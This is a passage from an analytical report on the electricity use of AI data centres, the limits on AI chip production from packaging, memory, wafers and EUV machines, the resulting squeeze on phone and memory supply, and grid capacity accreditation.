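That is 35% of the total, or an average of 19 GW. As expected, it is well below the 30 GW of chips sold. The table reduces the chip count to an average for 2025, using the factors from the GB300 example.

| Step | Power |
|---|---|
| All chips sold by the end of 2025, at full load | 30 GW |
| Average over the year, since many chips arrived late in it | 22 GW |
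| With cooling at its yearly average (PUE of 1.14 instead of 1.4) | 18 GW |
| With chips drawing 65% of their rated power | 12 GW |
| With three months between sale and switch-on | 10 GW |

The chip count implies an average power draw of about 10 to 12 GW, compared with the IEA's 19 GW. Heavier use of the chips cannot fully explain the difference, because they would average only 18 GW even if they ran at full rated power all year. Either Epoch AI has missed many chips or, more likely, the IEA's figure includes equipment that the chip count leaves out. A data centre built for AI also holds ordinary servers and storage, and some of its accelerators may be older than the sales data, which begin in 2022.

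The estimates of the yearly increase agree much better. If electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% to 169 TWh in 2025, they used 56 TWh more than in 2024, an average of 6.4 GW. The average stock of chips rose from about 10 GW in 2024 to 22 GW in 2025. Applying the same factors for cooling and utilisation to those 12 GW also gives 6.4 GW, or between 5 and 6 GW with a three-month delay. The inputs are not precise enough to justify such close agreement. With the 38% utilisation that Smith and colleagues' assumptions imply for 2030, the chip figure would be below 4 GW. Still, 2025 shipments seem very unlikely to have been half or double the estimate.

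The IEA also tracks the construction of 93 large AI data centres by satellite. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that their capacity grew tenfold in 24 months, to 17 GW in September 2026. This is less than Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW from nine months earlier, because many AI chips are in smaller or mixed data centres. Tenfold growth in two years is 3.2-fold a year, faster than the growth in chips, which suggests that a growing share of chips is going to the largest sites.

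### Forecasts for 2030

SemiAnalysis expects the American buildout to go "from +21GW in 2026 to +84GW by 2030". The 84 GW must be what the United States adds in 2030 alone, because a running total would mean that additions slow to an average of about 16 GW a year after 2026. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues instead describe a record buildout and expect data centres to buy more than 50 GW of on-site power equipment a year by 2029. If annual additions grow steadily between the two dates, by about 41% a year, they total roughly 236 GW from 2026 through 2030.

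The IEA's numbers are far lower. Its *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, put the capacity of the world's data centres at 120 GW and forecast another 120 GW by the end of the decade, with more than three-quarters of the addition for AI servers, as Portfolio reported. Consumption would reach 1,000 TWh a year, slightly above the April forecast. Average power use would then be 114 GW, or 48% of the 240 GW of capacity. Smith and colleagues assume nearly the same ratio between a site's average use and its grid connection, so the IEA's capacity figures are probably for facility power.

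| Forecast or estimate | Area | Added per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's total, divided by year | World | 15–17 GW in 2025 | AI chips sold, as facility power |
| TrendForce | United States | 15.5 GW in 2026 | Servers shipped, probably as IT power |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | United States | 21 GW in 2026, 84 GW in 2030 | New data centres of all kinds, as facility power |
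| IEA | World | About 30 GW on average to 2030, at least 22 GW of it for AI | Growth in data centre capacity, probably as facility power |

In the IEA's central scenario, AI capacity grows by at least 22 GW a year. That is only moderately more than the capacity of the AI chips bought in 2025, and it may be less than that of the chips bought in 2026. The scenario therefore implies that chip shipments, measured in gigawatts, will soon stop growing. Shipments could still grow somewhat to replace retired chips, because the IEA forecasts only the net increase in capacity. But most of the chips now running are less than three years old, so retirements will stay small for some time.

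The agency says its outlook is more moderate because it expects shortages of advanced packaging, memory and power equipment to persist for years. *Could data center growth halt by 2030?* (Amir, 2026) reports that Gartner, a research firm, warned in June 2026 that by 2030 the limit on AI might be access to power, not silicon.

So far the IEA's projection for the total has been accurate, with growth of 17% in 2025 in line with it. Its AI forecast, a tripling in five years, has been tested less. It requires growth of 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. Chip analysts have also sometimes forecast too low. Early in 2025, Morgan Stanley used packaging capacity to predict 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips for the year, but You and colleagues later estimated 2 million.

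Forecasts based on planned data centres risk counting projects that are never built. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in September 2025 that many proposed and even announced data centres "will never get built", as happened with many plans in the internet bubble of the late 1990s. In remarks reported by TRT World, Koomey pointed out that utilities and technology companies both gain from forecasts of rapid growth. Dominion Energy, the main utility in Virginia, had data centre orders for 47 GW by late 2025, and TrendForce calculated that OpenAI's announced partnerships alone could amount to almost 40 GW. Each figure exceeds the power needed by all the AI chips sold up to then combined.

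Koomey's warning barely applies to the estimates for 2025, which count chips that customers paid for. It also matters less for SemiAnalysis's forecast of 21 GW in 2026, because the buildings due to open that year were already visible from above when the forecast came out. SemiAnalysis tries to separate real campuses from those with no sign of credible development, and thinks reports of delays are often exaggerated. But data centres are built so quickly that satellites can't yet see most of the buildings needed for the 84 GW forecast for 2030.

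## What limits how many AI chips can be made in a year?

The forecasts for 2030 range from about 30 GW of new data centres a year worldwide to 84 GW in the United States alone. To meet the higher forecast, chipmakers would have to make several times as many AI chips as they do now. Every accelerator needs a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a place on a packaging line, so the scarcest of these limits how many accelerators can be made. Which of the three is scarcest has changed since 2023 and will probably change again before 2030.

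### From packaging to wafers

TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, its packaging process, grew almost fivefold in two years but still fell short of demand. It was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, according to industry estimates that Epoch AI collected.

Epoch AI used these estimates to calculate what share of each input the AI industry used in 2025. It multiplied the number of chips sold by the silicon, memory and packaging in each one, then divided by world supply. Factories make the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and package it about 8 weeks before, so Epoch AI shifted the supply figures to match. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but only about 12% of the processor wafers made with 3- to 5-nanometre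 processes.

Packaging and HBM were the bottleneck because AI companies already had about 90% of the supply of both, so they could get more only if manufacturers added capacity. They had only about 12% of processor wafers, and could still take more from makers of phones and PCs. Epoch AI had to estimate chip sales from revenue, but no likely error would close the gap between 90% and 12%.

By October 2025, spare capacity for processor wafers was disappearing. TSMC described both its wafer and packaging capacity for AI as very tight (StatementDog, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, 2025). Most of the industry then moved at once to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. According to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use this process, which had mainly been used for phone chips. Spare 5-nanometre wafers were little help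 for chips designed for the 3-nanometre process.

Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected AI to take just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and phones to take 437,000 wafers. Phones and PC processors share the remaining 40% or so, so total output must be at least 1.1 million wafers, with more than 600,000 for AI. At Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, the AI wafers are enough for at least 11 GW of IT power. This excludes Blackwell GPUs, which use an older process and were still expected to outsell Rubin in 2026.

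Companies that ordered late got little extra supply. According to Patel, when Google asked TSMC for more TPUs, TSMC offered perhaps 5–10% more for 2026, with any larger increase in 2027. Nvidia had ordered earlier and accepted contracts that it couldn't cancel.

Memory became scarce at the same time. A wafer of HBM holds about a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary memory, and the ratio is heading towards a quarter with HBM4, the version in Rubin. Each accelerator also carries more HBM than before. Nvidia raised the amount per GPU by 50% between Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra.

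Ordinary memory would give three or four times as many bits per wafer as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but it is too slow. Memory connects along the edge of the processor, where space is limited. Patel calculates that one HBM4 stack moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary memory in the same space moves 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, or 20 to 40 times less.

Packaging is still a problem. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that it was tight but easing. In July, though, C.C. Wei told investors that it was tight enough to limit customers' growth (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Both accounts may be right, because TSMC plans packaging capacity to match the wafers it can make, and a small error in the plan makes either one the bottleneck for a few months. A packaging shortage is easier to fix than a wafer shortage because other firms, including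 ASE and Amkor, can do some of the work, and Intel sells a competing process called EMIB. Wei said he welcomed it, since more packaging elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers.

### Nowhere to put the machines

Processors and memory are both in short supply because chipmakers don't have enough cleanroom space, the factory floor where they install their machines. A cleanroom has to be almost free of dust, and Patel says its air is replaced every three seconds. Chipmakers have nowhere to put new equipment until a building is finished.

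TSMC and the memory makers were late to expand. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, according to Chiam and colleagues. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built no new factories for three or four years. Patel expects few meaningful additions to memory floor space before late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, the US memory company Micron has bought an old factory in Taiwan from a maker of less advanced chips.

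Memory is so scarce that its makers can charge high prices. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's gross margin of 86%, when TSMC's was 67.7%. Memory makers are now spending heavily on chipmaking equipment. ASML (2026) expects its sales to them to grow by about 75% in 2026, compared with about 25% for its sales to makers of advanced processors.

TSMC raised its own budget for 2026 from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. It had nearly 20 factories under construction in October, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of that month's call with investors. The company used to stop adding capacity to a process once it had reached its target, but it has made an exception for 3 nanometres:

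| New 3-nanometre factory | Planned start of production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional factory | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

None of these factories will add output in 2026. Until they open, extra wafers have to come from converting 5-nanometre lines, speeding up work in existing factories and moving some production steps to factories with spare capacity. Chiam and colleagues expected such measures to push 3-nanometre output above 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of the year.

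### The machines that print the chips

Once the buildings are ready, the limit moves to the equipment inside them. Patel expects the main bottleneck by 2028 or 2029 to be ASML's EUV machines, which print the finest layers of a chip. He works out how many of them AI would need from his materials list for one gigawatt of Rubin chips:

| Type of wafer | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV exposures |
|---|---|---|
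| 3-nanometre processors | 55,000 | 1.1 million (20 per wafer) |
| 5-nanometre chips | 6,000 | } about 0.9 million together |
| Memory | 170,000 | } |
| Total | 231,000 | about 2 million |

An exposure is one pass of a whole wafer through the EUV machine. A 3-nanometre wafer has about 70 printed layers, of which 20 need EUV. Memory wafers need far fewer EUV layers. Even if the 5-nanometre wafers also took 20 exposures each, about 780,000 exposures would be left for memory, or between four and five per memory wafer.

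Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = 591,000 exposures a year

2,000,000 ÷ 591,000 = 3.4 machines per gigawatt

He rounds this to 3.5 EUV machines, which cost about $1.2 billion. The data centre they make chips for costs about $50 billion, so the price of EUV machines does not limit AI.

Patel estimates that chipmakers will have around 700 machines in 2030. He starts with the 250 to 300 they already had in March 2026, then adds 70 for 2026, 80 for 2027 and a number that rises gradually each year to about 100 in 2030. At 3.5 machines per GW, 700 machines could support 200 GW of AI chips a year. Patel usually counts only IT power, so the sites would need roughly 250 GW in total.

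By the same arithmetic, EUV machines are not the bottleneck yet. The existing 250 to 300 machines could support 71 to 86 GW a year if they made only AI chips, while the chips sold in 2025 need only about 12 GW of IT power. But if shipments kept growing by a factor of 2.35 each year, they would reach about 157 GW in 2028. The roughly 510 machines on Patel's schedule could not support that, even if they made only AI chips.

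### How firm is the ceiling?

ASML has raised its plans since Patel made the estimate. In April 2026 it planned to deliver at least 60 standard EUV machines that year and at least 80 in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). By July it planned 65 for 2026 and 30% more for 2027 (about 85), and was studying another 30% increase for 2028 (about 110), according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Patel had thought that ASML would reach only a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, even with a very aggressive expansion.

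The effect on the total is modest, because most of the machines in use in 2030 already exist or are on order. If ASML delivers 110 machines a year from 2028 to 2030, chipmakers will have 730 to 780 by the end of 2030 instead of 700. But a machine delivered in late 2030 won't add to that year's chip output, because ASML has to take each one apart, fly it to the customer, rebuild it and test it, which takes many months. On Patel's schedule, only about 600 would be in place at the start of 2030.

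The machines' speed matters far more. Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour is about a third of the 230 that ASML gives for its current model. The gap could arise because ASML's rating applies to one new machine under set conditions, while a working factory also has older, slower machines, loses time between batches and exposes difficult layers for longer to give them more light.

Epoch AI's wafer count allows a rough check of how many exposures EUV machines actually make. It puts world output from the 3-nanometre to 5-nanometre processes at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers for chips shipped in 2025. At 20 exposures per wafer, that is at most 70 million exposures. A fleet of 250 machines could make 148 million a year at Patel's speed and 453 million at ASML's. Memory makers use EUV too, but they are unlikely to have accounted for most of the 453 million, so the average machine did far less than its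 rating. The check doesn't show whether the machines were slow or were idle for lack of work. If they were idle, the true ceiling is well above 200 GW.

The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The starting figure is slightly above 200 GW because it uses 3.4 machines per gigawatt before rounding.

| Assumption | AI chips a year (IT power) |
|---|---|
| 700 machines at 75 wafers an hour, all for AI | 207 GW |
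| Only the 600 machines in place at the start of 2030 | 177 GW |
| ASML's higher delivery plan (about 755 machines) | 223 GW |
| All machines 13% faster | 234 GW |
| All machines at 230 wafers an hour | 635 GW |
| Three more exposures per memory wafer | 165 GW |
| Half the machines' time for other chips | 103 GW |

The 13% is the improvement promised for ASML's next model, which should process 260 wafers an hour and will be introduced in small numbers in 2027. ASML also sells upgrades, many of them software, for machines already in factories, and demand for these has repeatedly exceeded its forecasts. It has demonstrated a more powerful light source that should allow about 330 wafers an hour by 2031.

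ASML says that the latest memory processes need more EUV layers, and so more exposures per wafer, which lowers the ceiling on chip output. Memory makers plan to build memory cells in three dimensions, which would yield many more bits per exposure, but Patel doesn't expect that before the end of the decade.

The number of wafers needed for a gigawatt of GPUs also depends on how much power each GPU uses. Chiam and colleagues estimate that 25% of the phone industry's 3-nanometre wafers would make about 0.7 million Rubin GPUs, or 6.4 per wafer. At that rate, Patel's 55,000 wafers per gigawatt would yield about 350,000 GPUs, with 2.8 kW for each one and its share of the servers and networking. Nvidia has since raised Rubin's rated power. At 2.3 kW for the GPU alone, the total is closer to 4 kW, so a gigawatt would need fewer than 40,000 wafers. This raises the limit on production measured in gigawatts,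 but not the number of chips that can be made.

The most predictable reduction is the share of EUV time that goes to other products. With half of all EUV time, AI chips could reach around 100 GW a year, or about 125 GW at the site. That would cover the 84 GW that SemiAnalysis forecasts for the United States, with some left for other countries, so the EUV limit doesn't rule out the highest of the forecasts. It does leave little room for growth to continue at the recent rate. Sam Altman of OpenAI has spoken of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which Patel points out is about a quarter of Patel's ceiling, and OpenAI is only one buyer.

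### Why suppliers don't simply build more

An EUV machine is very hard to make. Its light source fires a laser at falling droplets of tin, hitting each one three times, and the last hit makes the tin give off EUV light. Mirrors from the German optics company Zeiss direct the light onto a mask, a reflective plate that carries the circuit pattern, and then onto the wafer. The mask and the wafer move quickly in opposite directions, and ASML has to keep them aligned to within about a nanometre. Patel estimates that each machine has about 18 mirrors, so 65 machines a year need fewer than 1,200. He guesses that fewer than a thousand specialists make them. The full supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies, and a shortage at any of them can delay the finished machine.

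The other reason for slow growth is that suppliers don't fully believe their customers. Chipmaking has a long history of booms followed by gluts, and an empty factory still costs billions. Patel describes a chain in which AI laboratories know they need a certain amount, Nvidia builds slightly less, and each company further down trims the figure again. If each of four suppliers in a row plans for 90% of what its customer asks for, the last one prepares for only about 66% of the original demand.

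Wei explained to investors why TSMC does this. He said he believed every customer was telling him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". Suppose two chip designers each honestly expect to win 60% of the same market. Their orders would add up to 120% of that market, so a supplier that filled both in full would build too much.

TSMC therefore checks the data centres itself. In July Wei said it looked at their progress, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips wouldn't end up in storage. By October it was sending teams to check construction and power supply in the United States. According to 张, Wei said the results were good and the cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC profits from more orders, but it also pays for the factories, so it has good reason to find out if data centres will lack power.

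Long contracts have started to reduce the caution. Chipmakers now have multi-year commitments from their customers and expect demand to exceed their supply until at least 2028, according to *ASML Holding NV* (2026), a transcript of the company's October results interview. Some want to order machines for 2029 and even 2030. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said that two increases of 30% would not be enough and that the company was looking for ways to add more from 2028.

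In July, TSMC said it saw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans. In October, it said equipment supply was tight but that it had prepared by working with suppliers well in advance.

### Ways round the limit

Older factories have a great deal of 7-nanometre capacity, which needs little or no EUV. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip, does about 312 trillion calculations a second at 16-bit precision, and the first Blackwells do about six or seven times as many. Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Dylan Patel, put the difference at only about three times and suggested that a modern design made on the old process might close much of that gap and add 50 or even 100 GW.

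Dylan Patel thought this unlikely, because large models run on many chips at once. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and a tenth of that between racks. Older processes fit less computing on each chip, so more of the data has to move between chips, which is slower. He cited two Chinese models that run up to 20 times faster on Blackwell than on its predecessor, Hopper, at a given response speed.

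That example partly weakens Patel's argument, because Hopper and Blackwell are made on the same generation of TSMC's process. The gain therefore came from design and networking, and some of it would carry over to a 7-nanometre chip. Patel accepts this, and also that buyers might turn to old factories if computing became valuable enough. The older chips would use more electricity for the same work.

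Samsung and Intel can both make advanced processors, and both are winning customers. Samsung has orders for Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, which TSMC will also make, and has entered the supply chain for Nvidia's data centre products. Intel has the support of the US government. But a chip designed for one company's process can't simply move to another's. Wei said it takes about five years to learn a process, test a design on it and reach volume production. He was talking about TSMC's competitors, but Patel, who isn't trying to sell TSMC's services, also rates them well below TSMC.

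More production at Samsung and Intel would relieve the shortage of factory space over the next few years. It would not raise the limit set by EUV machines, because both companies buy the same machines from ASML, and Patel's figure of 700 machines already includes theirs.

Elon Musk has proposed a chip factory called Terafab that would make a million wafers a month, more than any company makes on one process today. If the wafers were split between processors and memory in the same proportions as in Patel's list, 12 million a year would provide enough chips for about 52 GW. Making them would take around 175 EUV machines, nearly three times ASML's output for 2026. If Terafab made only 3-nanometre processors, it would need about 400 machines, more than the whole industry had in early 2026.

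Patel thinks that Musk could build the cleanroom in a year or two. He is much more doubtful about the manufacturing process, which depends on knowledge that TSMC, Samsung and Intel have built up over decades. Musk may have found a way to use TSMC's knowledge. In October 2026 Wei confirmed that TSMC was in talks with Terafab about using the planned factory's capacity. They had not reached an agreement, and Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any plant they shared. TSMC was also assessing Texas as a site for its own expansion. An agreement would give Terafab a proven process, but it would still have to wait for EUV machines.

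### The electricity that chip factories use

Chip factories also need a lot of power. TSMC reported using about 25 TWh of electricity in 2023, close to a tenth of Taiwan's total. That averages nearly 3 GW for all its products, including phone and PC chips. Running AI chips takes much more power than making them, since those sold in 2025 alone need 15 to 17 GW at full load.

Supplying the factories with electricity is difficult because they are concentrated in a few places. TSMC is building another 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan, an island that imports nearly all its fuel and closed its last nuclear reactor in 2025. In South Korea, Samsung and SK Hynix are developing a group of factories at Yongin, near Seoul, that planners expect to need roughly 15 GW when complete.

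## What do other chip buyers lose when factories turn to AI?

Phones, PCs, cars and games consoles use chips from many of the same factories that make AI chips. New factories take years to open, so for now AI companies get more chips mainly by taking a larger share of what existing factories produce. Other buyers get fewer processors and less memory, or pay more for them.

### From 12% of the wafers to most of them

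According to Epoch AI's figures for 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips had over 90% of CoWoS packaging and HBM. Buying all the remaining packaging capacity would have let them package only about 11% more chips. They had 12% of 3- to 5-nanometre processor wafers, or roughly 400,000. Doubling that would have taken only about one in seven of the wafers used for phones, PCs and everything else.

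AI has since taken a much larger share of TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Chiam and colleagues put it at just under 60% of output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares are not directly comparable with the 12%, because they cover a single process and include the ordinary processors and network chips in AI servers. On these estimates, other buyers' share falls from just over 40% in 2026 to 14% in 2027. If 3-nanometre output grew by 30% in 2027, those buyers would get about 18 wafers for every 40 they got in 2026. Output would have to almost triple for them to get as many wafers as before, and the first of TSMC's new 3-nanometre factories only start production during 2027.

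Some of this is a planned move to the newer 2-nanometre process. Patel expected Apple to take most of the 2-nanometre output in 2026 and close to half in 2027. TSMC plans to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity in 2027, according to 张.

TSMC's revenue from phone chips hasn't collapsed either. Phones' share of revenue fell from 30% in the third quarter of 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC posts record quarter results*) to 21% a year later (Market Business News, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*), but total revenue rose from $33.1 billion to $46.7 billion, so phone revenue stayed just under $10 billion. A 2-nanometre wafer costs more than a 3-nanometre one, so the same money probably bought fewer wafers.

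### What a quarter of the phone wafers would buy

Chiam and colleagues estimate that moving 5% of the phone industry's 3-nanometre wafers to AI in 2026 would allow factories to make about 100,000 more Rubin GPUs. In what they call a more extreme scenario, moving 25%, or about 109,000 wafers, would allow about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 chips.

Nvidia rates a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs at 227 kW, so the power needed for the racks is:

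700,000 ÷ 72 × 227 kW = 2.2 GW

At Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, the same 109,000 wafers come to about 2 GW. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows 5 MW for every 1,152 GPUs, which puts the total at about 3 GW with cooling and the rest of the site included. If the world installs 25 to 40 GW of AI chips in 2026, 3 GW is four to six weeks' worth.

A phone processor covers about one square centimetre, so a wafer yields perhaps 500 good ones. If 109,000 wafers went to Rubin chips instead, phone makers would lose processors for about 55 million phones, or nearly 80 phones for each Rubin. These would be expensive phones, because cheap ones use older processes. Most of the phones disappearing from the market are cheap, so a slump in phone sales frees fewer 3-nanometre wafers than the total fall in sales would imply. The extra phone processors would also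 need packaging and memory.

### Three or four bits for one

HBM and the ordinary memory in phones, PCs and servers are both types of DRAM, and manufacturers can make either from the same wafers. But HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, partly because the chips in a stack need room for vertical connections. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) put the ratio at 3 to 1 and said it would rise with each generation. By June 2026, a Micron executive said it was more than 3 to 1, according to S&P Global (2026).

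A Rubin rack holds 20.7 terabytes of HBM4, or 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) per GPU, according to Nvidia's datasheet. It also holds 54 terabytes of LPDDR5X, a low-power memory also used in phones. The table shows how much ordinary memory could have been made from the same wafers, and how many flagship phones that memory could have supplied at 12 gigabytes (96 gigabits) each.

| Memory per Rubin GPU | Amount | Ordinary memory given up | Phones |
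|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4, at 3 to 1 | 2,304 gigabits | 6,912 gigabits | 72 |
| HBM4, at 4 to 1 | 2,304 gigabits | 9,216 gigabits | 96 |
| LPDDR5X | 6,000 gigabits | 6,000 gigabits | 62 |

Each GPU therefore uses up the memory of roughly 135 to 160 phones, and about 40% of that has nothing to do with HBM.

This helps explain why estimates of AI's share of memory differ so much. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that HBM is only about 9% of the DRAM bits customers want in 2026, but it needs 22–28% of the wafer area because each bit takes three to four times as much area as in other DRAM. IDC's estimate is much higher, with AI orders and supply agreements taking up about half of the available DRAM and flash storage capacity. This estimate also includes ordinary server memory, and some of the long-term agreements may not be for AI. IDC (2025) had already described manufacturers moving production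 from consumer products to both HBM and high-capacity server memory.

A fall in shipments of consumer devices would free memory for AI chips. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% drop would release 27,690 million gigabits, equal to about 7% of all DRAM demand and nearly 80% of the year's demand for HBM. But these are ordinary bits, and the same production capacity would make fewer bits of HBM, enough to cover only 20–27% of that demand. The freed capacity could supply the HBM and LPDDR5X for about 1.8 million Rubins, or 8 GW at the site, which is still well over twice what a quarter of the phone wafers would allow.

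Chiam and colleagues expected a smaller fall of 10–15%, which would release 3–4% of DRAM demand. They thought memory makers had already planned for it, so little of the freed memory would be extra. Cheap phones also contain less memory than expensive ones, so making fewer of them frees less.

### Why AI buyers come first

TSMC hasn't raised its prices enough to balance supply and demand, so it has to choose whom to supply. According to Patel, it earns higher margins on AI and server chips than on phone chips because its lead over competitors is larger there. AI companies also sign orders they can't cancel and sometimes pay deposits, much as Google has done for gas turbines, whereas Apple has traditionally ordered about 10% too much and cut back during the year. But TSMC doesn't always favor AI accelerators. Patel says it would rather make Amazon's general-purpose processor, Graviton, than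 Amazon's AI chip, Trainium, because demand for ordinary processors is steadier.

Memory makers raise prices, and AI companies can afford the increases. Renting a gigawatt of computing costs $10–13 billion a year by Patel's figures, so leaving a finished site without chips for a month wastes roughly $1 billion.

Memory prices matter much more to a phone maker. Patel estimates that an iPhone's 12 gigabytes of memory used to cost Apple about $50 and now cost about $150, and that more expensive flash storage brings the total increase to about $150. Apple can pass that increase on to buyers of a $1,000 phone or absorb part of it. At the same increase per gigabyte of memory, a $150 phone with 4 gigabytes would cost over $30 more to make, which could wipe out the profit. Makers of cheap phones have also tended not to sign long contracts for memory. Some cloud companies, by contrast, have secured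 supplies through 2030 and 2031, according to ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage*.

High prices for ordinary memory also work against AI companies, because they give memory makers less reason to switch production to HBM. In the quarter Micron reported in December 2025, its gross margin was 66% on memory for cloud customers and 54% on memory for phones and PCs. The margin on phone and PC memory had risen by 17 percentage points in three months, even though Micron shipped fewer bits to those customers. Chiam and colleagues found that by March 2026, ordinary memory earned about as much as HBM sold under existing contracts, or more. Memory makers then had no reason to switch more wafers to HBM unless AI companies offered a higher price in the contracts for 2027. Phone makers gain little from this, since they still have to pay the high prices and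 compete with servers for ordinary memory.

### Fewer phones, and far fewer cheap ones

IDC expects the average price of a phone to rise by 28.7% in 2026, phone shipments to fall by 14%, and PC shipments to fall by 13.9%, to 255 million, according to Gangwar (2026) in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. The article was published on 3 December, after most of the year's sales had happened. Phone shipments in the third quarter were down a record 22% on a year earlier, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

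IDC has revised its forecast for 2026 shipments both up and down, but its forecasts for prices and for 2027 shipments have become much worse. The table's first row comes from The Straits Times' *Smartphone market set for biggest-ever decline in 2026 on memory price surge*. The 2026 figures in the second row come from Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026), *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*. The August figure for 2027 follows from the 72 million phones that IDC has since removed from its forecast.

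| Date of forecast | Shipments in 2026 | Average price in 2026 | Shipments in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | −12.9% | +14% | +2% |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | +27.6% | about −3% |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | +28.7% | −12.6% |

In March, Patel thought shipments might drop to 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. IDC now expects far more, with 1.09 billion in 2026 and 953 million in 2027, according to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026).

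The average price rises partly because fewer cheap phones are sold, so it doesn't follow that the same phone costs 29% more. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. That drop of 353 million is larger than the whole market's drop of 314 million, so sales of phones above $200 grow slightly. If the cheap phones cost $130 on average, their decline alone would lift the overall average from $455 in 2025 to about $585 in 2027, more than halfway to the $682 that IDC forecasts. Some of the phones that leave the under-$200 group will still be sold, but for more than $200.

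Phone companies as a group lose less than their customers. IDC expects the companies' revenue to grow by 1.9% in 2027, to $650 billion, while Android shipments fall by 15.8% and iPhone shipments by 2.8%. People who can only afford the cheapest models are the worst affected. In February IDC said phones under $100, a market of 171 million devices, would be "permanently uneconomical" even after memory prices settled.

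AI is the main cause of all this but not the only one. IDC also blames the economy and higher prices for processors and capacitors, according to IT之家's *IDC 预计：智能手机、个人电脑出货将连续 2 年出现双位数百分比下滑*. The end of Windows 10 boosted PC sales in 2025, and those buyers had less need for a new computer in 2026.

### When new memory factories open

Memory production is growing even without new factories. Micron expected the industry to ship around 20% more bits of both DRAM and flash in 2026. Its own growth would come mostly from improving its processes and getting more out of existing buildings. It also said supply would still fall well short of demand.

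Micron's new American factories will open over several years:

| Factory | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Idaho, first factory | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Idaho, second factory | In operation by the end of 2028 |
| New York, first factory | Supply from 2030 |

A factory produces its first wafers well before it reaches full output, so even the earliest of these factories will do little for buyers in 2027. IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028 and predicts that the average phone price will peak in the second quarter of that year. It forecasts that phone shipments will recover by 3.1% in 2028, to 982 million, still 22% fewer than in 2025.

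Consumers may not get much of the new capacity at first. IDC expects memory makers to give it to AI and server customers, who bring higher margins. Micron forecast that the HBM market would grow from about $35 billion in 2025 to around $100 billion in 2028, more than the whole DRAM market was worth in 2024. Part of that growth may come from higher prices, but any increase in HBM output will use wafers that could otherwise make memory for phones.

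## How much new load can the grid take each year?

Most American data centres still get their electricity from the public grid. A grid operator can safely accept another one only if enough power plants will be able to run when electricity is scarcest, such as at dawn in freezing weather or after sunset on a hot day. Nameplate capacity, the usual figure for new power plants, overstates how much they help at those times. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add more than 20 GW of solar and more than 20 GW of batteries a year, but less than 10 GW of gas plants in each of 2026 and 2027. By nameplate capacity, these additions total at least twice the 21 GW of data centres they forecast for 2026.

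### What a gigawatt of power plant counts for

Grid operators convert nameplate capacity into accredited capacity using a rating for each type of plant, its effective load carrying capability (ELCC). PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., calculates its ratings by simulating bad weather and breakdowns and adding up the demand that its plants could not meet. It then adds a small amount of one type of plant to the simulation, and separately the same amount of an imaginary plant that never fails:

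rating = unmet demand avoided by the real plant ÷ unmet demand avoided by the perfect plant

accredited capacity = nameplate capacity × rating

If a perfect plant avoids 100 MWh of unmet demand and a solar farm of the same size avoids 7 MWh, solar gets a rating of 7%. A 1 GW solar farm then counts as 70 MW.

The ratings below come from PJM's *Preliminary ELCC Class Ratings For Period Delivery Year 2028/29*. The 2028/29 and 2029/30 ratings apply to actual auctions, and the ratings for later years are only indicative.

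| Type | 2028/29 | 2029/30 | 2030/31 | 2035/36 | 2042/43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
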